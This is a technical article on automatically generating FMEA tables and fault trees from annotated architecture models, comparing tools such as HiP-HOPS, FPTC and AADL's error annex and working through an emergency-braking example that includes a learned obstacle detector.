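# Automatic generation of FMEA tables and fault trees from system models, including systems with learned components

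## FMEA, fault trees and architecture models

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis are methods for working out in advance how an engineered system can fail. An FMEA is a table that lists each way a part can fail and the effects on the system. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure of the whole system back through AND and OR logic to the component failures that cause it. Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing have used these methods for decades, mostly by hand.

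Software can do part of this work. An architecture model is a machine-readable description of a system's components, their ports and the connections between them. If engineers add a description of how each component fails, a program can follow the connections and derive the FMEA tables and fault trees. Such programs were developed for pumps, valves, relays and conventional code. Some systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network that detects obstacles for a car. It is much less clear whether the same kind of failure description fits these components.

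### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that people mix up in everyday English. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. For example, a programming mistake in a rarely used branch of a car's software is a dormant fault until the car runs that branch and computes a wrong distance. The wrong distance is an error, and if the car then does not brake, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because nothing downstream uses the bad value or something corrects it in time.

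A failure mode is the form a failure takes. A doorbell, for instance, can stay silent when someone presses the button or ring when nobody has pressed it.

Each component of a system is itself a smaller system that can fail. Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues (2006) explain in *Model-Based Safety Analysis* how one component's failure can cause another's. If component B depends on the output of component A, a failure of A is an external fault for B, which can produce an error in B and then a failure of B. Failures spread along the connections between components, so a model of those connections is useful.

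Fault tree analysts use "fault" more broadly, to cover every failure and also some events in which the component has not failed. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a relay that closes at the wrong moment because an upstream component triggered it. The relay has not failed, since it responded correctly to the signal, but its closing is still a fault.

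### FMEA: from cause to effect

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the classic form of the method. The analyst lists the items in the system and considers how each one's output could go wrong. The standard gives a minimum set of possibilities to check: the item may operate too early, fail to operate on time, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce degraded output. For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect on the item itself, on the next level up and on the whole system, and assigns a severity, from "minor" to "catastrophic" for failures that may kill someone or destroy the weapon system.

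Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Ninety per cent of failures are "open": the amplifier passes no signal, and the other keeps working. Five per cent are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier makes the system fail. The last five per cent cover 28 other modes, which the analysts count as critical to be on the safe side. Each amplifier therefore contributes two critical entries of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the four entries add up to a system failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Assuming that any failure of any part is fatal would give a probability ten times higher.

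The table has no row for both amplifiers failing open together. If they fail independently, the probability of this is (9 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is negligible here but might not be in another system. The omission is part of the method. The Department of Defense tells the analyst to treat each failure as "the only failure in the system", with some exceptions. If a failure would go unnoticed, the analyst must also consider a second failure. If there is a backup, the analysis must include the failure that brought it into use. Price and Taylor (2002) observe in *Automated multiple failure FMEA* that, in practice, teams of engineers generally consider only single failures.

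### Fault trees: from effect to cause

Fault tree analysis begins with the top event, a system failure that the analyst wants to explain. The analyst identifies its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, working back in small steps. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a dry tap. Either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst looks one step up the pipe instead of jumping to the possibility that the water company has cut off the supply. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The branches end in basic events, which the tree does not break down further. Most are internal failures of components, but they can also be human errors.

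From the finished tree the analyst extracts the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if no event can drop out without the rest ceasing to be enough. The number of events in it is its order. Kabir, in *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis and its application in model based dependability analysis*, works through a tree with three basic events, in which the top event needs both of two conditions:

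(X1 or X2) and (X3 or X1)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: X1 with X3, X1 with itself, X2 with X3, and X2 with X1. X1 is enough on its own, so the larger combinations that contain it are redundant. Two minimal cut sets remain, {X1} of order 1 and {X2, X3} of order 2.

The tree has an AND gate at the top, so at first sight the system looks as if it could survive any single failure. It cannot, because X1 sits under both branches. Probabilities make the difference plain. If every basic event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the events are independent, X1 contributes 10⁻³ to the probability of the top event and the pair contributes 10⁻⁶. (Adding the contributions like this is an approximation, and a good one when the probabilities are small.)

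A fault tree covers one top event and contains only the causes that the analyst thought realistic. An FMEA is broader, since it goes through every part whether or not anyone suspects it, but it follows one failure at a time. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend working in both directions, from effect to cause and from cause to effect. A few fault trees can be enough for a complex system. By their account, the Minuteman missile needed only three, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

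### Why engineers want to automate the work

Both methods are slow by hand. *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS* (Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues) describes manual analysis of complex systems as laborious and error-prone, and adds that projects often do it only once or twice in a system's life. Because the results are not linked to the design, engineers can't see how a design change affects safety until they repeat the analysis. *AutoSteve* (Price) reports that a large FMEA in the car industry can take several months, so engineers tend to leave it until they believe the design is frozen. Any design changes that result from the FMEA are then expensive.

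These problems were already known in 1980, when the Department of Defense acknowledged in the foreword to its FMEA standard that the most common criticism of FMEA was how little it did to improve designs. The department blamed analyses that were done late and in isolation from the designers.

Hand-made analyses also vary with the person who makes them. According to Joshi and colleagues, different safety engineers often produce substantially different fault trees for the same system, partly because they work from informal documents and spend much of their effort piecing together how the system is built. Price (1997) points out that an engineer filling in an FMEA table may also be inconsistent, describing the same effect differently on two rows or two slightly different effects in the same words. This makes it hard to collect all the failures that lead to a given symptom.

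Price also reports that AutoSteve, a tool that simulates electrical circuits with faults in them, went through 214 single failures of the 90 components in a typical car's exterior lighting in about a minute. An engineer could then finish the report within a day, while doing the whole job by hand might have taken several weeks. These are the developer's own figures, and electrical circuits suit automation unusually well because the tool can compute the effect of a broken wire or a stuck relay from the circuit diagram and a library of standard parts. Still, a saving of that size makes it practical to repeat the analysis after every design change. It also makes it possible to analyze multiple failures, which engineers had left out largely for lack of time, although the number of combinations soon becomes too large even for a program.

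As a remedy, Joshi and colleagues propose a model that the system's designers and safety engineers share. The safety engineers add failure behaviour to the design model. In many tools, they do this by attaching failure annotations to components, which relate what goes wrong inside a component and at its inputs to what goes wrong at its outputs. When the design changes, they update the affected annotations and rerun the tool.

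Sun, Fleming and Milich (2021), in *Defining and Reasoning about Model-based Safety Analysis*, warn that automation does not guarantee a good analysis and may breed complacency. They also relay a complaint that most innovation in the field goes into notations and algorithms, while very little research examines whether the safety model is valid. If the model is wrong, a program can still quickly derive results from it, and those results will reflect the error.

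### From hand-drawn trees to model-based tools

FMEA dates from the late 1940s, and an early specification of it was a US military procedure. According to Kabir, H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1961 to help design the Minuteman missile, and David Haasl of Boeing later applied them to the entire Minuteman system.

NASA was slower to accept fault trees and probabilities. Early in the Apollo programme, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the calculated probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home was unacceptably low. In response, NASA gave up such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It returned to fault trees and probabilities only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had already adopted them after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

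People have tried to generate fault trees by computer for nearly as long as they have used computers to solve them. Fussell (1973), in *A Formal Methodology for Fault Tree Construction*, built trees for electrical systems from circuit diagrams and component descriptions that did not depend on the system. A tree with 100 gates took about seven seconds on a UNIVAC 1108 mainframe. Lapp and Powers (1977), in *Computer-aided Synthesis of Fault-trees*, generated trees for a chemical process from a directed graph of how its variables and events influence one another. Fussell's work already contained the central idea of the later tools, which is to combine reusable knowledge about components with a description of how they connect.

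In the 1990s researchers combined the idea with computer-aided design. One early notation, the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation, described each component as a module that generates failures, passes them on or turns them into others. Its models were separate from the design, so they went out of date as the design changed. A successor attached the failure expressions to the architecture model itself. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), which appeared in 1999, also works on a model of the system and builds both fault trees and FMEA tables. Around the same time, Price and his colleagues at Aberystwyth were turning a 1991 research prototype into AutoSteve, and Ford funded a version that ran inside a commercial design program.

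Papadopoulos and colleagues place HiP-HOPS among the compositional tools, which combine the failure descriptions of single components into a description for the system. They contrast these with tools that inject faults into a formal model of the system's behaviour and search for the consequences. They count AltaRica, a language from 2000 for describing systems through states and events, in the second group. AADL (the Architecture Analysis and Design Language) followed in the mid-2000s and later gained an annex for describing errors. In 2021 Sun and colleagues cited a judgement that HiP-HOPS, AltaRica and AADL with its error annex were the only languages in the field to have matured beyond research prototypes. They added that researchers still had no agreed definition of the field.

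### The example: an emergency-braking system

A simplified emergency brake for a car illustrates how the tools work and where they run into difficulty. It has two separate channels for detecting obstacles. In one, a camera sends images to a learned obstacle detector, a neural network trained on example images. In the other, a radar sends its signal to a conventional processing unit. Both channels report to a brake controller, which brakes if either reports an obstacle. The camera and the radar share a power supply.

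| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | None in the model | Power to the camera and the radar |
| Camera | Power | Images to the learned obstacle detector |
| Learned obstacle detector | Images | Obstacle report to the brake controller |
| Radar | Power | Radar signal to the radar processing unit |
| Radar processing unit | Radar signal | Obstacle report to the brake controller |
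| Brake controller | Obstacle reports from both channels | Brake command |

The model ends at the brake command. It does not include the brakes or the power supply to the detector, radar processing unit and controller.

This system can fail in two ways that matter. The car may not brake when it needs to, or it may brake when it does not need to, which is also dangerous because a car that stops hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind. These failures correspond to the doorbell that stays silent and the one that rings unprompted, and each is the top event of its own fault tree. The layout in the table is not yet enough to build either tree because it does not show how a camera, a radar or a neural network can fail.

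## How a component's failure behaviour is written down

Before a tool can build a fault tree for the emergency brake, someone has to write a failure annotation for each of its six components. The annotation lists the component's internal failure modes, with their failure rates where known. It also has an expression for each possible output deviation, giving the combinations of internal failure modes and input deviations that cause it. A deviation is a departure from the intended input or output, such as a missing signal or a wrong value.

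In mathematical terms, an output deviation is a Boolean function of the component's internal failure modes b₁, …, bₘ and its input deviations i₁, …, iₙ:

output deviation = f(b₁, …, bₘ, i₁, …, iₙ)

Each variable is true if the failure has occurred and false otherwise. The basic notations build f from AND and OR alone, so an extra failure can never make a deviation disappear, and a given combination of causes either always produces the deviation or never does.

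### The HiP-HOPS notation

In HiP-HOPS, the name of a deviation consists of a failure class and a port, joined by a hyphen. Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures*, annotate a simple pump like this:

| Output deviation | Meaning | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission-outflow | Nothing leaves the pump | Omission-power OR mechanical_failure OR blockage OR Omission-inflow |
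| Commission-outflow | The pump delivers when it should be off | Commission-power |
| Low-outflow | Too little leaves the pump | partialBlockage OR Low-power |
| High-outflow | Too much leaves the pump | High-power |

The names without a port, such as blockage, are internal failure modes, which start inside the pump. A power cut reaches the pump as Omission-power and leaves it as Omission-outflow.

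A tool uses only the causes in such a list. Low-inflow is not listed as a cause of Low-outflow, so in a model with this pump a weak flow upstream would have no effect downstream. This is probably a simplification for the example, but the syntax does not distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight.

To find the deviations, engineers use a variant of the hazard and operability study, a method that applies a fixed set of guide words to each flow in a plant. *Continuous Assessment of Designs and Re-use in Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Papadopoulos, Grante and colleagues, 2005) describes how they ask whether each output could be missing, appear when it should not, be too high or too low, or come too early or too late. They then look for causes inside the component and at its inputs. According to *A Synthesis of Logic and Bio-inspired techniques* (Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues), analysts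 may choose their own classes of deviation as long as they use them consistently across the model.

A failure can change class on its way through a component. Some components are designed to fail silent, which means that they stop sending when they detect an error. Papadopoulos and colleagues write the behaviour of such a component in abbreviated form, with O for omission, V for value and C for commission:

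O-out = V-in OR C-in

A component can turn a wrong input value into a missing output. This is often an improvement, since the next component can detect a missing value more easily than a plausible wrong one.

The 2005 paper shows what happens to an annotation when designers add this kind of protection. A function X first has two expressions:

- Omission-O = OmissionX OR Omission-I
- Commission-O = CommissionX OR Commission-I

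Here O is the output, I the input, and OmissionX and CommissionX are internal failures. The designers then add a monitor that silences X whenever it would produce an unwanted output. Commission-O drops out, and one expression remains:

Omission-O = OmissionX OR Omission-I OR Commission-I

This version makes the design look more reliable than it is in two respects. It leaves out CommissionX, although the system still loses its output when an internal fault makes the monitor silence X (unless OmissionX now covers that case). It also includes no failure of the monitor itself. A later HiP-HOPS study of a car's pre-collision system, summarized by Papadopoulos and colleagues, addressed the second problem by adding an event called "miss" for errors that a protective mechanism lets through. For function X, this would restore the lost expression in a weaker form, as Commission-O = miss AND (CommissionX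 OR Commission-I).

Engineers store the annotation on the component in the design model, which they may have drawn in an ordinary engineering tool such as Matlab Simulink. *Enhancing the EAST-ADL Error Model with HiP-HOPS Semantics* (Sharvia, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014) attaches it to a particular implementation, so that two suppliers' versions of the same sensor can have different failure data. Engineers can also annotate a whole subsystem, for instance to record that electromagnetic interference silences all its outputs. The tool then joins this cause by OR to those it finds in the subsystem's parts. The basic notation cannot express the order of failures, because A AND B is the same whichever comes first. Experimental extensions add operators for order and for NOT.

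### Annotating the braking system

Two failure classes, Omission and Commission, are enough for the emergency brake. In the two sensing channels, Omission means that information about a real obstacle is missing, and Commission means that information about a nonexistent one appears. For the power supply and the brake command, Omission means that the power or the command is absent. Commission-brake is a brake command given when there is no obstacle.

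Six internal failure modes can contribute to missed braking:

- K: a fault in the brake controller stops it from sending the command.
- P: the shared power supply fails.
- C: the camera has a fault and delivers no usable images.
- D: the learned detector receives good images of an obstacle and does not report it.
- R: the radar has a fault and delivers no usable signal.
- M: the radar processing unit receives a good signal and does not report the obstacle.

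K′, C′, D′, R′ and M′ stand for the internal failures that produce a false obstacle or a false command. Both ends of a connection share a name here to keep the expressions short.

| Component | Expression for missed braking | Expression for unneeded braking |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Omission-power = P | None |
| Camera | Omission-images = C OR Omission-power | Commission-images = C′ |
| Learned obstacle detector | Omission-cameraReport = D OR Omission-images | Commission-cameraReport = D′ OR Commission-images |
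| Radar | Omission-signal = R OR Omission-power | Commission-signal = R′ |
| Radar processing unit | Omission-radarReport = M OR Omission-signal | Commission-radarReport = M′ OR Commission-signal |
| Brake controller | Omission-brake = K OR (Omission-cameraReport AND Omission-radarReport) | Commission-brake = K′ OR Commission-cameraReport OR Commission-radarReport |

The last row has an AND because the controller brakes if either channel reports an obstacle. Both reports must be missing for the car to fail to brake, but one false report is enough to make it brake unnecessarily. The second channel therefore makes missed braking less likely and unneeded braking more likely. If the controller braked only when both channels reported an obstacle, the AND and the OR would swap.

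P occurs in only one row. The annotations of the camera and the radar refer to missing power at each component's own input and don't mention the other component, so the tool can find the shared supply only by following the connections.

Some of the entries are judgement calls. The cell in the first row is empty on the assumption that a power fault never produces a false obstacle, though a voltage dip that disturbs the radar conceivably could. There is also no class for late reports, so if the detector recognizes a pedestrian half a second late, the engineer has to count that as D or leave it out. D has the same form as a broken camera, which may or may not suit the misses of a neural network.

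### FPTN, FPTC, component fault trees and AADL

Other notations record much the same information. Grunske and Han compare several of them in *A Comparative Study into Architecture-Based Safety Evaluation Methodologies using AADL's Error Annex*. Their example is a fire alarm in which a smoke sensor sends a signal to a software control unit, which starts the sprinklers.

The oldest is FPTN, the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation of 1993. The engineer draws a box for each component, lists the failures that enter and leave it, and writes equations inside. For the control unit, one of them is:

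Sprinkling:o = Smoke_detected:tl || Smoke_detected:o

The suffix "o" stands for omission, "tl" stands for too late, and the two bars mean OR. The expression means that the sprinklers stay off if the smoke signal comes late or never comes. Other entries in the box list the failures the component generates itself and those it catches, with probabilities.

FPTN models are separate from the design and also cannot handle loops, in which a component's output eventually affects its own input. Grunske and Han find the same weakness in HiP-HOPS and component fault trees, and consider it a major one because many real control systems contain feedback. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who developed HiP-HOPS, agree that loops can cause trouble but say they are often a symptom of a modelling error.

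Wallace's Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC), from 2005, attaches its rules to the architecture model and was also an attempt to deal with loops. The rules run from input to output. In the style that Haider, Gallina and Zornoza Moreno, in *FLA2FT*, describe, each side of a rule names a port and a failure type. Two rules for the brake controller might be:

- cameraReport.omission and radarReport.omission → brake.omission
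- cameraReport.omission and radarReport normal → brake normal

The tool places a failure token at a component, applies the rules and passes the resulting tokens along the connections. In a loop, it repeats this until no connection receives a token it did not already have. Haider and colleagues used this method to trace coarse value errors on the inputs of a satellite's attitude control system to a wrong torque command. Each run covers only the failure, or combination of failures, that the analyst injected. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the number of runs grows very rapidly when a system has many failure modes. Like the Boolean expressions of HiP-HOPS, the rules can't record a sequence of events.

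Component fault trees are a graphical alternative. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel (2004), in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, give every component a small fault tree with input and output ports as well as basic events and gates. For the brake controller, Omission-brake would be at the top, above an OR gate whose inputs are K and an AND gate over the two missing reports. This is the same Boolean function as in the table. Engineers keep the small trees in separate files or component libraries, and some tools now link them to the design. Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)* explains how to create one from a part in SysML, a general language for modelling systems. The gates are static, so a component fault tree cannot represent a component that moves from one state to another. Researchers later developed state-event fault trees for such components.

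AADL's error model annex describes failure behaviour starting with a component's states. In Grunske and Han's example, the smoke sensor has three: error-free, unavailable and babbling. Two events, each with a rate of 10⁻⁷, move it from error-free to one of the other states. An unavailable sensor omits the smoke signal with probability 1, while a babbling one sends false signals at a rate of 10⁻³. The error model goes into a library. A short clause on the component links to it and sets the two event rates, so several components can share one model.

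*Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2* (Feiler, Hudak and colleagues, 2016) describes a revision that adds a hierarchy of error types and lets engineers declare whether a component is the source of an error, passes it on or stops it. The annex describes abnormal behaviour independently of how the system manages it, and engineers design the recovery mechanisms in the main AADL model. An engineer could therefore declare that a controller stops a wrong value when its code does not. *Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues) describes a different approach, which inserts the faults into a model of the system's normal behaviour.

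### What all these notations assume

Lisagor (2010) treats such notations as one family, which he calls failure logic modelling, and derives a common structure for them. *Towards a Unifying View of Fault Propagation Analyses and Notations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) defines a more general formalism that encompasses earlier notations. The notations in the family also share several assumptions about how systems fail.

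All of these notations need a finite list of deviations. A good list makes different engineers ask the same questions in the same words. *The AADL Error Library*, by Procter and Feiler, presents one that has become part of an international standard. But a deviation missing from the list can't appear in any fault tree, and the classes are coarse. A distance wrong by ten centimetres and one wrong by fifty metres are both value failures unless the notation distinguishes them. The FPTC tool that Haider and colleagues use has separate types for subtle and coarse value errors. Inconsistent annotations can also hide failures. If the radar's annotation has a Late failure at the output but the next component's annotation provides only for Omission, the analysis doesn't propagate the failure past the connection between them.

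The logic is also local, in that an expression refers only to the component's own ports and internal failures. An engineer who replaces the radar therefore needs to rewrite only one row of the braking table. Because an annotation contains nothing about the component's surroundings, engineers can also put it in a library and reuse it in another system.

Finally, failures travel only along connections in the model. Both HiP-HOPS and AADL can pass a failure from a processor to the software that runs on it, and engineers can define additional paths in the AADL annex, but only if they think of them. The braking model, for example, has no power supply for the detector and the radar processing unit. An engineer could count a loss of power to them under D and M, but if both units share a fuse, the tool would treat one blown fuse as two independent failures.

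### How far engineers can reuse an annotation

In a 2005 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues, who developed HiP-HOPS, examined where reuse fails for ordinary hardware and software. They begin with a favourable case, a normally closed valve that opens when a computer signals it. The valve has four internal failure modes (blocked, partially blocked, stuck open and stuck closed), and its annotation gives causes for six deviations of the outgoing flow. They consider this annotation reusable because the valve has few, well-defined ports and does the same simple thing wherever it is installed.

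The developers mention that the valve's failure rates may have to change with the environment, and that its table assumes flow in one direction. The expression for unwanted flow at the outlet also includes unwanted flow at the inlet as a sufficient cause, although a shut valve would hold that flow back. The expression has no variable for whether the valve is open, so it covers the worst case. This is safe, but it gives too many causes in a system where the valve is nearly always shut.

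According to the 2005 paper, engineers will generally have to redo the annotation for each application if a component is programmable or its function varies. The exception is a component designed to fail in the same way everywhere, such as a communication controller for a time-triggered network, in which each computer may send only at set times. If the computer behind the controller sends too early, too late or without reason, the controller turns the failure into an omission. Wrong values can still pass undetected. This pattern holds for any application if the real controller meets its published specification, and the developers warn that someone must verify this before relying on the pattern.

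Walker and colleagues sound more optimistic about reuse in 2009. They describe failure data as mostly independent of context and extend reuse from pumps to other types of hardware and software. The earlier account is more convincing because it explains why reuse works for the valve but not for programmable parts. The group's later overview also returns to sensors and actuators as its examples of reusable components.

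These papers provide little practical evidence. Volvo tried the tool on a steer-by-wire prototype with hundreds of components. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the first annotation was "far from trivial" but that reuse then saved substantial effort. They don't give hours for the annotation or the savings, and the savings came within one evolving design, where most components keep their function between versions. Carrying annotations over to a different product is harder.

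In the braking system, the annotations for the power supply, camera and radar could come from a library. The radar processing unit and the brake controller run software written for this car, so by the developers' rule engineers would have to work out those expressions again for the next one. If they copied the controller's row into a car that brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, the AND in that row would be wrong. The analysis would show that the car can still brake after losing either channel, when losing just one would prevent it from braking.

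## How a tool derives the fault tree and the FMEA table

A tool uses each annotation exactly as the engineer wrote it, even if it contains a wrong AND copied from another car, and connects it to the others. HiP-HOPS automatically follows the connections in the model to build fault trees, reduces the trees to minimal cut sets and rearranges the cut sets into FMEA tables.

### Tracing a failure back through the model

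The tool starts with a deviation at one of the system's outputs, which becomes the top event, and looks up its expression. Each internal failure mode in the expression becomes a basic event. For each input deviation, the tool follows the connection to the component upstream, finds the output deviation of the same class there and substitutes its expression. The tool repeats this until no connected components remain, as Kabir, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe in *A model-based extension to HiP-HOPS for dynamic fault propagation studies*.

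For missed braking in the example car, the top event is Omission-brake:

1. The brake controller's row gives K OR (Omission-cameraReport AND Omission-radarReport).
2. The camera report comes from the learned detector, so Omission-cameraReport becomes D OR Omission-images.
3. The images come from the camera, so Omission-images becomes C OR Omission-power.
4. The power comes from the power supply, so Omission-power becomes P. Nothing in the model feeds the supply, and the branch ends.
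5. On the other side, the radar report comes from the radar processing unit, so Omission-radarReport becomes M OR Omission-signal.
6. The signal comes from the radar, so Omission-signal becomes R OR Omission-power. The tool has already developed Omission-power, so it attaches the existing branch here as well.

The complete fault tree is therefore:

K OR ((C OR D OR P) AND (R OR M OR P))

In *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues describe the sharing in the last step as a deliberate feature of HiP-HOPS. Strictly speaking, the result is a network, because one branch can sit under several gates. P appears twice in the formula but is a single event. In their 2005 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that these shared branches reveal common inputs to channels that engineers had assumed were independent.

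A generated tree may look different from one an engineer would draw, because its shape follows the layout of the system, but both can be correct. As Stamatelatos and colleagues explain, A AND (B OR C) is the same function as (A AND B) OR (A AND C), so one problem has many correct trees.

### Loops

Tracing backwards would never end if the connections formed a loop. Suppose a later version of the car has a tracking unit that uses the detector's last report to select the part of the image the detector searches next. If the detector can't work without this selection, and T is a fault that stops the tracking unit from providing it, the annotations would include:

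- Omission-cameraReport = D OR Omission-images OR Omission-selection
- Omission-selection = T OR Omission-cameraReport

The missing report and the missing selection each lead back to the other. Grunske and Han counted such loops as a weakness of HiP-HOPS, but Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that the tool includes the circular logic only once and issues a warning, so that an engineer can check whether the loop is real or a modelling error. In this case it would keep D OR Omission-images OR T and drop the reference back to the start.

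The rule makes sense for omissions. A missing report can sustain itself around the loop, but something else has to start it, and the three remaining terms are the possible starting points. The developers say that it is normally possible to work out the final effect of an initial failure once the system has settled. The rule is less informative about a feedback controller, because a wrong value may shrink or grow each time it goes round the loop, and a Boolean expression can't distinguish between the two.

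### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

The classic way to find the minimal cut sets also starts at the top event. *MOCUS*, a help page from the software company PTC, gives the rules. The program keeps lists of events and gates. If a list contains an OR gate, the program makes a separate copy of the list for each of the gate's inputs. If it contains an AND gate, the program puts all the inputs into the same list. When only basic events remain, the program deletes every list that contains all the events in another list.

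In the braking system, the OR gate at the top produces two lists. One contains only K, and the other contains the AND gate, which becomes a pair of missing reports. The camera report can be missing because of C, D or P, and the radar report because of R, M or P, so the pair expands into nine lists:

| | R | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | {C, R} | {C, M} | {C, P} |
| **D** | {D, R} | {D, M} | {D, P} |
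| **P** | {P, R} | {P, M} | {P, P} |

The last list, {P, P}, is simply {P}. It makes the other four lists with P in them redundant. Together with {K}, six minimal cut sets remain:

{K}, {P}, {C, R}, {C, M}, {D, R}, {D, M}

The tool found {P} even though no engineer had written down that one power fault disables both channels. If an analyst had drawn the tree by hand and entered "camera loses power" and "radar loses power" as separate events, the result would have been a cut set containing both events instead of {P}, and the two sensing channels would have seemed to survive any single failure.

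### Unneeded braking

The second fault tree for this car starts from Commission-brake. The same substitutions give:

K′ OR C′ OR D′ OR R′ OR M′

This tree has no AND gate, so its five cut sets each contain one event and are already minimal. Every failure that produces a false obstacle or a false command is a single-point failure, meaning it causes the top event on its own. The second channel gives no protection against these failures under the either-channel rule.

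Requiring both channels to agree would reverse the problem. Unneeded braking would then have one single-point failure, {K′}, and four pairs. Missed braking would have six single-point failures, since the loss of either channel would cause it. With only two channels, the designers must choose which danger the redundancy protects against.

### Turning cut sets into an FMEA

The minimal cut sets also contain the cause-effect links a tool needs for an FMEA. *A Method and Tool Support for Model-based Semi-automated Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Papadopoulos, Parker and Grante, 2004) describes a tool that first generates a "forest" of connected fault trees and then translates it mechanically into a table.

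For each basic event, the tool collects the minimal cut sets that contain it. If the event forms a cut set by itself, the corresponding system failure is a direct effect. If it belongs to a larger cut set, the system failure is a further effect, which occurs only when the other events in the set also occur.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with four component failures, A to D, and two system failures. The minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C} for system failure 1, and {A}, {B} and {C, D} for system failure 2. Sorting them by component failure gives this table:

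| Component failure | Direct effects | Further effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | System failures 1 and 2 | None |
| B | System failure 2 | System failure 1, together with C |
| C | None | System failure 1, together with B; system failure 2, together with D |
| D | None | System failure 2, together with C |

An FMEA limited to single failures would show no system effect for C or D, and only one of the two system failures that B can contribute to. The table contains only minimal combinations of failures. For example, B and C together lead to both system failures, but the row for C does not list system failure 2 with B because B alone causes it.

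Starting from the system failures is much faster than working forwards from component failures, because the tool avoids testing pairs of component failures that don't cause a system failure. Walker and colleagues calculate that a system with 1,000 possible component failures has about half a million such pairs to consider when working forwards. They report that the whole process typically takes seconds for systems with hundreds of components, although the number of cut sets can still become a problem in large models.

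HiP-HOPS produces one table for direct effects and a longer one for further effects. Combined, they look like this for the braking system:

| Component | Failure mode | Direct effect | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | P: supply fails | Missed braking | None |
| Camera | C: no usable images | None | Missed braking, with R or M |
| Camera | C′: images show a false obstacle | Unneeded braking | None |
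| Learned obstacle detector | D: does not report an obstacle in good images | None | Missed braking, with R or M |
| Learned obstacle detector | D′: reports a false obstacle | Unneeded braking | None |
| Radar | R: no usable signal | None | Missed braking, with C or D |
| Radar | R′: signal shows a false obstacle | Unneeded braking | None |
| Radar processing unit | M: does not report an obstacle in a good signal | None | Missed braking, with C or D |
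| Radar processing unit | M′: reports a false obstacle | Unneeded braking | None |
| Brake controller | K: does not send the command | Missed braking | None |
| Brake controller | K′: sends a false command | Unneeded braking | None |

"None" in the third column means the failure causes neither of the two top events by itself, but it may still be harmful. A car with a failed camera has lost its protection against a radar fault, and the driver may not know. The Department of Defense's standard required analysts to consider a second failure when the first was hidden in this way. The further effects cover a second failure for every failure mode.

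Engineers can also use the table to change the design. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded from their work on Volvo's steer-by-wire system that a function should fail silent if its omission has only marginal effects but its commission or wrong values are catastrophic. If all its failure modes are catastrophic, it needs a fault-tolerant architecture. The learned detector roughly fits the first case, since the radar channel covers a missing report but nothing covers a false one. The designers might therefore add a check that suppresses doubtful reports. This would prevent some cases of D′ but also suppress some correct reports, which would then count as D, making the pairs {D, R} and {D, M} more likely.

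### Calculating the probability of a system failure

If the engineer has entered failure data, the tool can also estimate how likely each top event is. The simplest model gives a component a constant failure rate λ. If nobody repairs it, the probability that it has failed by time t is

q = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation holds as long as λt is small. For a component that someone repairs at a constant rate μ, the tool needs the unavailability, the share of time for which the component is out of order. In the long run this is λ/(λ + μ). HiP-HOPS also accepts other models, including Weibull distributions, in which the failure rate changes with age.

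The tool then multiplies the probabilities of the events in each minimal cut set, which assumes that the events are independent. Finally, it combines the cut sets, usually by adding their probabilities. Ruijters and Stoelinga call this the rare event approximation in *Fault Tree Analysis*.

Suppose that each basic event has a rate of one per million hours and that nobody checks or repairs the car for 1,000 hours. Each event then has a probability of about 10⁻³. For missed braking, the two single events contribute 10⁻³ each and the four pairs 10⁻⁶ each, for a total of 2.004 × 10⁻³. Because the pairs contribute so little, a better radar would barely reduce this car's risk, while a second power supply would nearly halve it. Unneeded braking has five single events, so its probability is about 5 × 10⁻³.

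Calculating upwards through the tree gate by gate, without the cut sets, gives the wrong probability because it treats the camera and the radar as if they had separate power supplies. Each channel fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³, and multiplying the two gives 9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding K brings the total to 1.009 × 10⁻³, about half the correct figure. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an extreme case of the same error, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event with a probability of 0.1. The gate's true probability is also 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01.

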